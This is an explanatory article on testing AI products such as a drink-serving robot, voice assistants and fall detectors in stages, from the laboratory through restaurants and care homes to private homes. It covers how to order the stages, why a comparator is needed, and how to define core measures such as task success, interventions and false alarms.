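# Testing AI Products in Stages, from Restaurant Pilots to Care Homes and Private Homes

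## What staged field testing is and why a laboratory result needs it

Staged field testing checks whether an improvement to an AI product still works outside the laboratory. Testers take one product through a planned series of real settings, each more open than the last or with more vulnerable users. A series might begin in a restaurant, move to a hospital or care home, and end in private homes. The products include serving robots, voice assistants and home sensor systems. A redesign usually prompts the testing. In a redesign, designers change the product to remove a fault or harm, and the change works in laboratory tests.

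In a hypothetical laboratory test, a robot takes drink orders by voice, and its prompts lead to 20 misunderstandings per 100 orders. The designers rewrite the prompts so that the robot asks for one thing at a time and reads the order back, and misunderstandings fall to 10 per 100. The company now wants to know whether the new prompts will reduce misunderstandings as much for a diner whose friends talk over the robot, a care-home resident who hears poorly, and a person who lives alone and has nobody to ask what the robot said.

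A redesign that halves misunderstandings in the laboratory, from 20 to 10 per 100 orders, may not halve them in a restaurant, even if the new prompts work exactly as well as before. Suppose noise in a full restaurant causes another 20 misunderstandings per 100 orders, which no rewording can prevent. The old prompts now produce 40 and the new ones 30, so the redesign still prevents ten misunderstandings, but that is a reduction of only a quarter. The retained effect is the improvement in the field divided by the improvement in the laboratory. It is 10/10, or 1, when measured in misunderstandings per 100 orders, and 0.25/0.50, or 0.5, when measured in proportions. Both figures are correct, so the team has to choose its scale before the trial, when nobody knows which will make the product look better.

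The calculation also needs a comparator, something to measure the redesign against at the same stage, usually the old design or ordinary service. A team that tested only the new prompts in the restaurant would compare their 30 misunderstandings with the old prompts' 20 in the laboratory and conclude that the redesign had made things worse. "Misunderstanding" must also mean the same thing in both places. Core measures are the few outcomes that testers define and record the same way at every stage.

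### Openness and vulnerability

A setting is more open when the testers have less control over who enters, what those people do, the layout, and who is present to help. Vulnerable users are less able than most people to notice, avoid, report or recover from the product's errors, or to refuse its use. Openness and user vulnerability can change separately, but a plan that moves from restaurant to care home to private home changes both, so they are easy to mistake for a single scale of difficulty.

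Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024), in *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, point out that delivery robots operate in spaces where people live and work. Testers on a city pavement don't choose who encounters the robot, but most pedestrians can step aside or complain to the operator. In a laboratory session with people who have dementia, the testers control nearly everything about the room, but the participants may be unable to say that something has gone wrong.

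Care homes and private homes can have equally frail users but differ in how controlled the setting is. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two. A care home usually has somewhat standardised rooms and staff on site who can reset a device once trained. Private homes have no formal staff, often go a long time between visits, and differ in furniture, lighting and clutter. A woman who tries a voice assistant in a care home and then in her own flat has the same hearing and memory in both, but her flat is a far less controlled setting.

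How open a setting is depends on both who can enter and whether anyone is there to step in. A restaurant lets in strangers but has waiters who can help, while a private home keeps strangers out but has nobody to step in. The first stage of testing therefore often suits a controlled venue, which is a real place with staff present and a narrow task, such as a restaurant, canteen or lobby. Even there, testers can't assume who the users will be, since a diner may also have dementia.

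### What the laboratory establishes, and where its result can fail

The laboratory test of the new prompts establishes cause and effect, which field trials struggle to do. *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2023) explains the logic. Experimenters change one thing, here the prompts, and keep the room, the task and the robot the same. They assign participants at random to the old or the new version, so only chance determines which group fast talkers and people with poor hearing end up in. If the difference in misunderstandings between the groups is too large to be chance, it must come from the prompts.

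A laboratory result holds for the participants, task and room in the study. Its ecological validity is how far it extends to real situations. According to *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), laboratory studies give up ecological validity in return for control. A result may not extend to real use if the users, tasks, surroundings, bystanders, length of use or amount of expert help are different.

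People volunteer for laboratory studies, and volunteers are not typical of the people who will encounter a product. In *Exposing real-world challenges using HRI in the wild* (HRI is human-robot interaction, the field that most of this evidence comes from), Cass, Striegnitz and colleagues ran a robot in a busy college hallway. They suspect that a laboratory would have brought them mostly people who wanted to engage with a robot. Some passers-by in the hallway avoided it altogether, apparently from fear, annoyance or reluctance to draw attention to themselves. The difference is greater with older people. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues list hearing and sight loss, cognitive decline and little experience with digital devices among the barriers that older people face. In *Studying Drink-Serving Service Robots in the Real World*, Langedijk, Odabasi and colleagues report that some care-home residents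 had great trouble following a synthetic voice that the researchers had judged very natural.

Tasks also change outside the laboratory, because customers don't simply do what an experimenter asks. *Human-Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) describes how a robot in an electronics shop asked one of the book's authors what they were looking for. The author mentioned perhaps a camera for a daughter, some batteries, and just looking around. After a long silence, the robot repeated its question and asked the author to speak slower and closer. A test built on clear single requests would have missed this failure.

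The hallway trial shows that a laboratory measure can stop predicting the outcome that matters when the task changes. The robot asked passers-by to press a number on a keypad, standing still in one condition and turning to follow them in the other. Of the 1,658 people who passed, 714 engaged with it, if only by looking, and 108 pressed the number. Turning raised engagements from 313 to 401, a statistically significant increase, but completed tasks rose only from 51 to 57, which was not significant. A laboratory test of attention alone would have made the movement look like a success. Cass and colleagues had assumed that attention would lead to help. They think some people walked on because they saw that pressing a number met no real need of the robot or anyone else.

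Sound is the most obvious way surroundings matter. The hallway robot's voice was exactly as loud as the background noise, which its designers learned only afterwards. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues add that shifting light, pets, steps and narrow corridors in homes interfere with sensing or movement. *On the importance of posture and the interaction environment* also reports that where an interaction happens strongly affects how it turns out.

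Field tests also involve people whom nobody recruited. *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* (Liang, Babel and colleagues, 2026) describes passers-by who share a space with a robot but never intend to use it. *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment* (Blair, Gregory and Foster, 2025) describes a social robot in a church that got in the way of what some people wanted. At a restaurant table, the bystanders are also customers. A friend may answer for the person the robot is addressing, and prompts that ask for one thing at a time give the friend more chances to do so.

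Laboratory sessions are short. In *RFM-HRI* (2026), which tested a robotic version of the trolley that holds a hospital's emergency supplies, a session lasted about 20 minutes, of which seven or eight went on trials with the robot. People behave differently around a new machine, and *A Service Robot in the Wild* (2024) lists this novelty effect among the things a test in real social settings must consider. In *Studying robots outside the lab*, Blond (2019) followed one robot through Danish elderly care for two years. People's reactions can worsen or improve with time. A joke in a prompt may become tiresome by the second week, while Langedijk and colleagues saw some residents grow comfortable with a touchscreen they had at first hesitated to use.

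The last difference is expert help, which is easy to overlook because the helpers often write the report. An intervention is any act by a person, on site or at a distance, that keeps the product working or prevents harm. When researchers repeat a robot's sentence so that a resident can understand it, they have intervened. If the resident then has a drink, the researchers are partly responsible. Help is most extensive in a Wizard of Oz test, where a person secretly or openly controls functions that the product appears to perform itself. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) dates the term to around 1980. Commercial users get much less support. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) cites observations of coffee robots in Japan, where workers faced frequent, often daily, errors and had to work out repairs on their own.

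### Four questions that one test rarely answers

A company that asks whether its redesigned robot "works" may be asking whether it does its job, whether the redesign improves it, whether it is safe enough, or whether people want it. These questions can have different answers. New prompts may clearly improve a robot that still gets one order in ten wrong. That error rate may be tolerable when a student receives still water instead of sparkling, but not when a care home resident with diabetes receives sweetened juice. Even a robot that makes no mistakes may go unused because residents prefer staff to bring their drinks.

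Different questions need different kinds of test. *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* distinguishes naturalistic studies, in which researchers observe use without experimental control, from field experiments, in which they introduce a robot into its target setting and vary part of its design. In shadow mode, testers run the product on real cases and record its output, but nobody acts on that output.

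| Kind of test | Does it work? | Does the redesign improve it? | Is it safe enough? | Do people want it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory experiment | For those users and tasks | Yes, under those conditions | Reveals hazards, not how often they occur in use | First impressions of volunteers |
| Wizard of Oz test | Not for functions a person controls | Yes, for wording or manner | Only with a person in control | First impressions |
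| Shadow mode | Yes, for accuracy of output | Yes, if both versions run on the same cases | Shows errors, not their consequences | No |
| Naturalistic field study | Yes, at that site | No, without a comparator | Shows common problems at that site | Yes, if it lasts |
| Field experiment | Yes, at that site | Yes, at that site | Shows common problems at that site | In part |

Safety is the hardest of the four to settle with a small trial. If a harm occurs independently in one order out of 1,000, a trial of 200 orders has about an 82 per cent chance of producing no cases. Testers therefore need to decide what they will accept by setting two rules in advance. The advance rule is the result the product must reach before the next stage begins. The stopping rule is the event or rate that halts a stage or sends the product back to an earlier one.

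Learning whether people want the product takes longer, and the helpers have to leave first. Langedijk and colleagues leave the question of usefulness to a phase in which staff work with the robot without helpers, and their own experiments ended before that phase.

### The case against the laboratory, and the reply

Researchers have called for tests outside the laboratory for two decades. In *Robots in the Wild*, Sabanovic, Michalowski and Simmons (2006) proposed observing people and robots in open, inhabited environments to improve robots' design. Malte Jung and Pamela Hinds used the same title in 2018 for a broader criticism of the field's theories. According to Langedijk and colleagues, they argued that researchers rely too heavily on controlled studies of single individuals, which gives an oversimplified view of human-robot interaction. A robot in a real setting affects how people treat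 one another, and a study with only one person cannot detect that effect.

The publication record supports the complaint that research focuses on single individuals. In *Non-Dyadic Interaction*, Schneiders, Cheon and colleagues (2022) reviewed 587 full papers from the field's main conference between 2006 and 2020 and found that 164, or 28 per cent, involved more than one person or more than one device alongside a robot. The share had reached 36 per cent in 2020, so practice was shifting, although group studies can still take place in a laboratory. Sebo, Stoll and colleagues, including Jung, reviewed research on robots in groups and found that small changes in a robot's nonverbal behaviour and personality alter how the group behaves.

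It is hard to tell what caused a result in a field test. *Vid2Real HRI* (2024) calls isolating and controlling variables a substantial challenge in real-world studies. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) adds that researchers cannot directly reproduce individual encounters in the field, and that they often need laboratory experiments to learn how people react to a change in a robot's behaviour. If misunderstandings in the restaurant fell after the redesign, the cause might be better prompts, a quiet week, or waiters who had learned to tell diners what to say. Practical obstacles add to the difficulty. *Peeking Ahead of the Field Study* (2026) reports interviews with five researchers who all considered field studies necessary, but described unreliable hardware, trouble recruiting the right participants and a shortage of suitable places that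 they could control.

The reply is much weaker against a field experiment than against a single uncontrolled pilot. If the robot switches between old and new prompts at random from table to table, a quiet week affects both versions alike. However, *An Introduction to Causal Inference Methods for Observational Human-Robot Interaction Research* acknowledges that randomising would be infeasible or unethical in some settings. Two versions of the same prompt on alternate days could confuse a resident with dementia.

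Jung and Hinds give a good reason to test outside the laboratory, but their argument does not by itself require stages. Stages are needed because moving directly from the laboratory to a private home changes the users, tasks, surroundings, bystanders, length of use and expert help all at once. If the improvement disappears, nobody can tell whether poor hearing, a loud television or the absence of a helper caused it, and meanwhile the errors affect the people least able to deal with them. A restaurant trial changes the noise, the company and the orders while most users can still correct a mistake and a waiter is nearby. If the new prompts fail there, the designers can look for causes in the surroundings before considering causes specific to the residents.

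## Choosing the stages and their order

Field tests often move from restaurants to care homes to private homes, but that order does not suit every product. A team can work out the right order by writing down what the laboratory tests showed, listing the circumstances those results relied on, and looking for settings that change those circumstances a few at a time.

### From a laboratory claim to a sequence of settings

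The claim should fit into one sentence that a later trial could prove wrong. "The new prompts make the robot easier to understand" is too vague, because no count of orders would contradict it. A testable version for the drink-serving robot might be "When adults with normal hearing order a drink in a quiet room, the old prompts lead to 20 misunderstandings per 100 orders and the new prompts to 10." This version includes the users, task, surroundings, comparison and measure.

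The team then lists the conditions that the claim depends on. The claim already includes quiet and normal hearing. Other conditions are harder to spot because they were present in the laboratory without anyone planning them. Only one person spoke at a time, everyone had agreed to talk to a robot, the session ended before the prompts became tiresome, and an engineer restarted the robot when it froze. The team can find such conditions by watching the session recordings and asking what could have made each successful order fail.

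After that, the team marks which conditions each candidate setting would change. A busy restaurant adds noise, but most diners hear about as well as the laboratory participants did. A care-home lounge in mid-afternoon may be quieter than the restaurant, but its residents hear less well, forget more and meet the robot every day. In a private flat, the engineer and everyone else who might restart the robot are gone.

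The more conditions a trial changes at once, the harder a failure is to explain. If a trial changes one condition and the improvement disappears, there is one possible explanation. If it changes two, there are three, because either change could be responsible, or both together. In general, n changes leave 2ⁿ − 1 possible explanations, so a failure after moving straight from the laboratory to a private home, which changes six conditions, including the users and the expert help, has 63.

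This arithmetic slightly overstates the benefit of staging, because a new condition can combine with an old one. Diners may cope with the prompts in a noisy room, and residents with poor hearing may cope in a quiet one, but noise and poor hearing together may cause both the prompts and the staging plan to fail. The team should therefore keep recording the noise level after the restaurant stage.

The order of the stages also depends on whether the robot's errors are recoverable, meaning that someone can notice and correct them before they do lasting damage. A diner who gets orange juice instead of water can send it back, but a glass of plain water is dangerous for care-home residents who have trouble swallowing and need thickened drinks. Recoverability can matter more than the number of new conditions a setting adds. A setting that adds only one should still come late if that condition is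 the absence of anyone who could help.

Here is one plan that follows from this procedure.

| Setting | New condition | Worst credible harm | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with recorded restaurant noise | Noise | A participant drinks something they are allergic to | Experimenter beside the robot |
| Restaurant at a quiet lunchtime | Real orders; companions at the table | A diner drinks something they are allergic to | Waiter; engineer on site |
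| Same restaurant on a full evening | Crowding | A child runs into the robot and broken glass cuts them | Waiter; parents; engineer on site |
| Care-home lounge with a helper | Poor hearing and memory | A resident who needs thickened drinks chokes on water | Helper at once; nurse in the building |
| Same lounge for two months without the helper | Daily use; no helper | The same, but staff notice later | Care staff, between other tasks |
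| Private home while a carer is present | Unfamiliar layout and furniture | The user trips over the robot | Carer |
| Same home between the carer's visits | Nobody else there | The user falls and lies undiscovered | Remote operator, if the user can call; carer at the next visit |

The redesign changed only the prompts, but several of the harms involve collisions and falls. People in a trial interact with the whole robot, so the team has to consider every harm it could cause them.

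The care home takes up two rows because introducing residents and removing the helper are separate changes. In the first of these trials, the team could prevent the worst harm by leaving out residents who need thickened drinks. But the company could not then claim that the robot was ready for those residents, because the trial would not have tested it with them.

Seven trials take a lot of time and money. A small company might merge the two restaurant trials and accept that a failure will be harder to explain. Merging the last two rows is harder to justify, because the change between them is that nobody is there to help. A company that sells only to care homes can skip the private homes, because the last stage should be the place where people will actually use the product.

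### Care homes before private homes?

The plan puts the care home first because it has staff on site. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compare the two settings on five points, and the comparison shows where that reasoning holds.

| | Care home | Private home |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Staff usually on site, with scheduled rounds and set ways to call for help | Family, visiting carers or community services, often with long gaps |
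| Rules | Aged-care regulation, infection control, audits and the home's own procedures | Consumer, tenancy, privacy and safety law; habits differ between households |
| Layout | Repeated room types, although furniture moves | Different in every home and changing over time |
| Technical help | Some access to IT and maintenance teams; trained care staff can reset devices | Remote support, occasional local help, or the household itself |
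| Mobility aids | Many walkers, wheelchairs, hoists and oxygen stands in rooms and corridors | Varied, with storage places that often change |

Supervision, layout and technical help are all reasons to start in the care home. Mobility aids may be a reason not to if the robot moves, because a corridor full of walkers and oxygen stands has more obstacles than many living rooms, and people who use walkers fall easily. The drink-serving robot could avoid this problem by staying in one corner of the lounge during its first weeks.

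Care home rules can also cause failures that don't help predict how a product will do in private homes. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues note that care homes must keep evacuation routes clear, which limits where a large robot can wait or dock, and that staff need surfaces they can wipe down. A manager might turn the robot away because its charging station narrows a corridor. That problem is unrelated to the robot's prompts, and the same station might fit easily into a flat.

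For some products, a private home is an easier place to test than a care home. A voice assistant doesn't move around and usually serves one or two people. In the home of a healthy older couple, it hears the same two voices every day, and either partner can unplug it. In a care home's shared lounge, it has to deal with a television, changing staff and a dozen residents, some of whom never agreed to have it there. A team testing the assistant could reasonably start with the couple, then move to the lounge, and test it last with a person with dementia who lives alone.

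### When the restaurant should not come first

Restaurants make a good first stage for the drink-serving robot because most diners can correct a mistake and a waiter is nearby. Neither reason applies to robot-assisted feeding, in which a robotic arm brings food to the mouth of someone who cannot easily feed themselves. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) treat the restaurant as the harder setting. They say that existing systems have been tested in laboratories and homes, but that restaurants, which they describe as dynamic and unsupervised, remain largely unexplored.

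A person who needs feeding is as dependent in a restaurant as at home, so starting in a restaurant gives the team neither a less vulnerable user nor better help. A waiter can replace a wrong drink, but is unlikely to know how a particular customer swallows or how to move a robotic arm away from their face, while a caregiver at home may know both.

Kashyap and colleagues asked six people with disabilities to imagine eating out with such a robot. In sessions of about 75 to 90 minutes, participants described a meal aloud while an AI image generator turned their words into a storyboard. They saw a picture of a robotic arm but did not eat with one.

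Their requests show that eating in a restaurant places demands on the robot that a quiet meal at home mostly would not. One participant wanted voice control that would ignore other people's conversations and background noise. Another wanted the robot to communicate with a beep, and several others also preferred signals that would not interrupt conversation at the table. Participants imagined the arm raising a glass for a toast, passing shared dishes, turning over a slippery menu and taking a bank card out of a wallet.

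This evidence shows which conditions users expect to matter, but not how often a robot would fail under them, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not include caregivers or restaurant staff. There has been some testing in public dining settings. Kashyap and colleagues describe earlier work by Nanavati and colleagues, who used a feeding robot in homes, offices and cafeterias. A cafeteria is a useful middle step because other people are around, but the user can choose a quiet hour and bring a caregiver. The procedure therefore suggests testing a feeding robot first in a laboratory, then in a home with a caregiver present, then in a cafeteria and finally in a restaurant.

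For some products, a restaurant pilot isn't useful at any stage. A home sensor that detects falls at night has to work in the dark, around bedding, and with people who get up half asleep, conditions that a restaurant can't reproduce. It might be tested first in a controlled setting such as a furnished test flat, then in a care-home bedroom where night staff can check every alarm. A restaurant is a suitable first stage only if the product does the same task there as in later stages and the users are better able to cope with errors.

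### What the existing schemes offer

Several published schemes for staged testing differ in what they divide into stages. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose the one closest to a sequence of settings. It moves from simulation to laboratory checks, then very small pilots, then field studies, with the same core measures throughout.

Simulation lets a team test dangerous or awkward situations without exposing anyone to them. Engineers can make a simulated robot lose track of its position in a cluttered flat a thousand times and measure how quickly it recovers. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues consider good results necessary before moving to the laboratory, but not proof that a system will be reliable in use. They note that video collections for fall detection are often small and use staged falls. A team can use recordings to test whether the drink-serving robot's speech recognition copes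 with restaurant noise, but not to test its new prompts, because a different question would have drawn a different answer from the customer.

In the laboratory, representative users try the product for the first time. The team tests the emergency stop, the distance at which the robot approaches people, its recovery from basic faults, the consent procedure, and the privacy controls. Pilots then run for weeks or months in a real setting, where the team looks at false alarms, how the product fits into staff routines, and whether residents understand its controls and can reverse its actions. Long-term deployments show how often parts fail, how much maintenance the product needs, and whether people still use it after the novelty wears off. They also last long enough for a randomised trial.

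This scheme describes what a team should look for at each step, but it does not set a score for completing the step. The team still has to write its own rule for when to move from a pilot to long-term deployment.

**ARIA** (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), a programme run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), varies how people use a product. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing confirms that an application can do what its developer claims. In red teaming, testers try to make it fail. Field testing examines what happens when people use it normally.

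*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The applications were chatbots for three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around dietary needs, and planning trips. For model testing of the meal task, NIST used a fixed script of eight prompts, which included requests for hamburger and hot dog recipes suitable for a vegetarian, a person with a nut allergy and a person with coeliac disease, and one request for the food as raw as possible. Red teamers tried to obtain recipes with forbidden ingredients, while field testers planned meals to suit their own needs or preferences.

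NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. The scale goes up to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because their tasks differ. Across the three levels of testing, though, the trip planner scored worst in red teaming, the television guide in field testing and the meal planner in model testing, so ordinary use was not always the hardest test. The meal planner may have scored worst in model testing because the script was full of requests that could make somebody ill, which most people planning dinner don't make. Three applications and a handful of prompts are too few to establish a pattern.

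In all three cases the application's overall score equals its worst level, so good results in ordinary use did not cancel out a bad result elsewhere. The drink-serving robot should be scored the same way. If it gives a diabetic customer sweetened juice in a scripted laboratory test, the team should not overlook that failure because the robot had no problems during a month in a restaurant where nobody mentioned diabetes. The team could also use red teaming before moving the robot to each new setting. In a restaurant, waiters could do this before opening time by interrupting the robot, changing their orders halfway through and claiming allergies that the menu doesn't list.

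ARIA does not make one level a gateway to the next. NIST describes field testing as something to conduct alongside the other two.

GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* adds that the programme does not certify products, and that later rounds will let agencies or industries adjust the scores to the risk they are willing to accept. It is unclear when such a round will take place. On its programme page, updated on 30 September 2026, NIST does not mention ARIA and invites comments on a newer evaluation framework, TEVV-Athlon. Bordoloi's (2026) *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* reports that the agency also started a separate programme in August 2026 to test models on previously unseen data. Neither development shows that ARIA has ended.

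*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) divides the work of evaluation into six stages, so a team could go through all of them in a single restaurant. Evaluators find out what matters to people in a setting, design a test, run it, analyse the results, explain them to decision-makers, and monitor the product afterwards. Each stage produces a document that the next one builds on. In the paper's example, school staff worry that teachers will rely too much on a chatbot. The evaluators turn this worry into behaviour they can observe, such as how often a teacher checks a quiz the chatbot wrote.

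The first of those stages is worth repeating in every new setting. Restaurant staff might worry about slow service. Care staff might worry that residents will drink less if a robot replaces the person who used to sit down and encourage them, a concern no restaurant trial would have raised. Schwartz and colleagues also describe proxy scenarios, which use a safer situation in place of a risky one. A team could give restaurant volunteers cards that say "no sugar" and count how often the robot follows them before using it with residents whose health depends on such restrictions.

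FRAME, a research forum based at Virginia State University, aims to carry out this kind of evaluation on a large scale. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) explains that large panels of people use commercial AI systems remotely on realistic tasks, and the forum turns the records into indicators that organisations can compare. A remote panel suits a chatbot better than a robot that people might trip over. The forum's distinction between types of evidence is more useful here. Benchmarks show what a system can do in principle, a pilot shows what happened in one place, and studies across many sites over time show what tends to happen. If the designers of the drink-serving robot tested it in one restaurant, one care home and one flat, they would have three local results. To make a claim about restaurants in general, they would need to test in several.

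Medicine has the longest experience with testing in stages. Morley, Morton and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI*, reviewed 41 papers and arranged their advice into four phases: preclinical, exploratory, definitive and post-market surveillance. In the preclinical phase, developers show that an AI system is a sensible answer to the clinical problem. Before building the system, they should also define the outcomes they will measure, preferably in public, so that they cannot switch to more convenient ones later.

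The exploratory phase tests accuracy in three steps. Developers first use data held back from the training set. They then use data from a different group of patients or a different period, and finally data that reflect the variety of live practice at several clinical centres. Each step makes the test data less like the training data. Post-market surveillance follows because some harms take a long time to appear.

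Morley and colleagues mention DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline that was then in preparation and came out in 2022. It covers the small, early studies in which clinicians first use an AI decision-support system with real patients. It lists what researchers should disclose about such a study, but not what result would justify a larger one.

Technology readiness levels are the oldest and broadest of these schemes. NASA developed the scale, which now has nine levels, to judge whether technology was mature enough for a space mission. A component that works in a laboratory is at level 4, a prototype that works in its operational environment is at level 7, and a system that has worked successfully in actual use is at level 9. The scale helps an engineer decide whether a robot is ready to leave the workshop, but a level means little without a specified environment. A robot that has served diners for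 years may be at level 9 for restaurants and much lower for care homes.

### Involving vulnerable people before they face the risk

A plan that leaves frail people until last may produce a robot that does not suit them. By the time a care-home resident meets it, the company has already set its height, voice and way of taking an order to please diners. Changing these would be expensive, so the company may prefer to call the resident's difficulties a training problem. In trials by Langedijk and colleagues, residents struggled to follow a synthetic voice, which shows how easily a team can misjudge users it has not yet met.

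Testing in restaurants first can also lead a company to drop features that residents need. Reading every order back takes time and may irritate a diner in a hurry. If the company removes the feature for that reason, residents who hear poorly will never benefit from it.

But people can influence a design long before they face its risks. The six participants in Kashyap and colleagues' study gave detailed requirements for a feeding robot without being fed by one. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend involving older adults and caregivers early, partly because a system that doesn't meet their expectations about privacy and trust may need a costly redesign once it is in the field.

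Early involvement can include months of design work as well as interviews. For *Towards Considerate Embodied AI*, Bai, Han and colleagues (2026) brought together 22 people for three hours a week over 14 weeks to design robots for an emergency department, a rehabilitation facility and a sleep clinic. Participants started with storyboards, then made cardboard models and finally full-scale prototypes. Bai and colleagues argue that realistic prototypes reveal problems that can't be seen in sketches, such as a lack of space or people's discomfort near the machine.

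The participants included healthcare workers, programmers and an artist. Staff know a great deal about patients but cannot simply speak for them. Bai and colleagues note that healthcare workers put patients' safety first, while patients may feel that monitoring technology keeps them under surveillance. If a care home sends only its nurses to a design workshop, it will hear a lot about safety and perhaps little about surveillance.

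One weakness of the reply is that imagining a robot is different from using one. A person with advanced dementia may be unable to discuss a storyboard, and a person who can discuss it may still be wrong about what they will tolerate every day. The team could close some of this gap before the restaurant trial by visiting the care home with a loudspeaker and playing the old and new prompts to residents who agree to listen. This would show whether people with poor hearing can follow the words, at very little risk because nothing moves and nobody drinks anything.

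The team's findings there should then limit what the restaurant stage can change. If residents need the robot to read their order back, the team can offer a faster setting in restaurants for impatient diners, but it should keep the read-back in the care home version.

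## Choosing measures that can be compared across settings

Once the team has settled the order of the stages, it has to define its core measures so that each one counts the same thing in every setting. If "orders completed" counts drinks that reach a table when the product is in the restaurant, but drinks that residents wanted when it is in the care home, the team can't learn anything about the prompts by comparing the two.

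A measure's value can change between settings even when its definition and the product stay the same. Suppose the robot gets stuck once in every 50 orders. At a lunch with 50 orders an hour, it needs help every hour, but in a lounge with ten orders an hour, it needs help every five hours. The team has to record the conditions at each stage, such as noise and the number of orders, along with the results. In private homes, the team also needs measures of how difficult each home is for the robot.

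### Seven core measures

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend a set of core measures that includes near misses, false alarms per resident per day, changes in carers' workload, how long a system takes to recover from failures, and how often people mute it, pause it or opt out. The set would suit the drink-serving robot if it also included task success and interventions.

| Measure | Definition for the drink-serving robot | What can shift its value when the robot is unchanged |
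|---|---|---|
| Task success | Orders in which people get the drink they asked for, out of all orders begun | Noise, companions, more complicated requests |
| Errors by severity | Wrong drinks, collisions and near misses, graded by the harm they could have done | Users' health and their ability to notice a mistake |
| Interventions per hour | Acts by any person that keep the robot working or prevent harm, per hour of service | Orders per hour; how readily people nearby help |
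| Recovery time | Minutes from the start of a fault until the robot is serving again | How soon someone notices and whether they know what to do |
| False alarms per day | Calls for staff when nothing is wrong | Hours of use; users' habits and movements |
| Staff workload | Minutes spent on drinks and on the robot, compared with ordinary service | How long drinks took before; who does the extra work |
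| Refusals and abandonment | People who decline, and people who begin an order and give up, out of all those the robot approaches | Whether there is another way to get a drink; whether people feel able to refuse |

Measuring task success requires a record of the right answer that does not come from the robot. In a restaurant, an observer could wait until the drinks arrive and ask diners what they ordered. Some care-home residents will have forgotten by then, so the observer has to write down each request as the resident makes it. The team should record requests this way in the restaurant too, because a diner who asked for water and got juice may say that juice is fine.

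Testers should grade the severity of errors as well as count them. The grade should reflect the worst harm an error could credibly have caused, because the actual harm depends partly on luck. If the robot serves the wrong drink in two out of 100 orders in both the restaurant and the care home, its error rate has not changed, but a mistake that a diner simply sends back is serious for a resident with diabetes. Reporting the count and the grade separately shows that the added risk comes from the change in users rather than a change in the robot's performance.

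It can be hard to decide what counts as an intervention. *Habilis-β* (2026), which presents an AI model for controlling robots, gives a clear rule. The robot repeats its task for a fixed period, typically an hour, and testers record an intervention whenever the robot exceeds a time limit or an operator stops it. The time limit makes settings easier to compare because people's patience varies. A waiter might step in after a robot hesitates for ten seconds, while a busy care worker might leave it for five minutes.

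The choice of which hours to count matters just as much. *AutoInspect* (2024) describes a walking inspection robot that needed 25 interventions during a long industrial deployment. The researchers classed 12 as minor, nine as serious and four as fatal to the run, such as restarting all the software. They calculated a mean of 78 hours between interventions, leaving out the minor ones. Including those lowers the mean to about 41 hours. But the robot spent only 13 hours on its missions, so it needed nearly two interventions per mission hour.

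Testers also have to decide which kinds of human help count as a failure. In *The STRANDS Project*, Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues (2016) describe running mobile robots in an office building and a large care facility in Vienna. They measured how long each robot ran before it failed beyond recovery or an expert had to step in unasked. Help from non-experts nearby did not end a run. When something pressed the robot's bumper, a switch cut the motors and the robot asked anyone nearby to push it clear. In the two deployments of 2015, these requests succeeded 177 times, or about three times a day, and the longest run lasted 28 days. In a flat with nobody at home to push the robot clear, that run would have ended the first time something pressed the bumper.

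The same project shows why the number of completed tasks is a poor basis for comparison. In 2015 the office robot completed 4,631 tasks and the care robot 865, although both spent slightly more than half of their permitted hours working. Checking a door takes a moment, while giving people information can take tens of minutes. The share of time spent working is also hard to compare, because studies define it differently. *Sobi* (2021) gives 69 per cent for a robot that patrolled a building, but that is fault-free patrol time as a share of an eight-hour day. Hawes and colleagues counted time on tasks as a share of the hours the robot was permitted to run, so the figures do not show which robot was more reliable.

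The team should measure recovery time from when a fault starts, not from when someone notices it, so that it includes any hours a robot spends frozen in an empty flat. One long fault can also distort the mean. If nine faults take two minutes each to fix and a tenth lasts 14 hours overnight, the mean is about 86 minutes and the median is two. The team should report the median and the longest time, and say who fixed each fault.

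False alarms matter more for a home sensor than for a drink-serving robot, and research on fall detectors shows that a detector can have a good accuracy score and still raise many of them. A detector's specificity is the share of harmless movements that it ignores. In *Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Using Machine Learning*, a specificity of 95.5 per cent meant more than five false alarms an hour. A detector that judges 120 harmless stretches of movement an hour and mistakes 4.5 per cent of them for falls will raise 5.4 false alarms an hour on average.

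The number of false alarms also depends on the wearer. *Fall Detection in Individuals With Lower Limb Amputations Using Mobile Phones* describes a test in which three people carried a phone in their pocket for two to seven days. Nobody fell, so every alarm was false. The detector's accuracy was comparable to its laboratory result, but at a setting meant to catch 90 per cent of falls, it raised 1.0, 4.6 and 1.1 false alarms a day for the three people. A simpler method, which raised an alarm whenever movement passed a fixed threshold, produced 4.9, 357.0 and 4.4. With either method, an average across the three people would misrepresent each person's rate.

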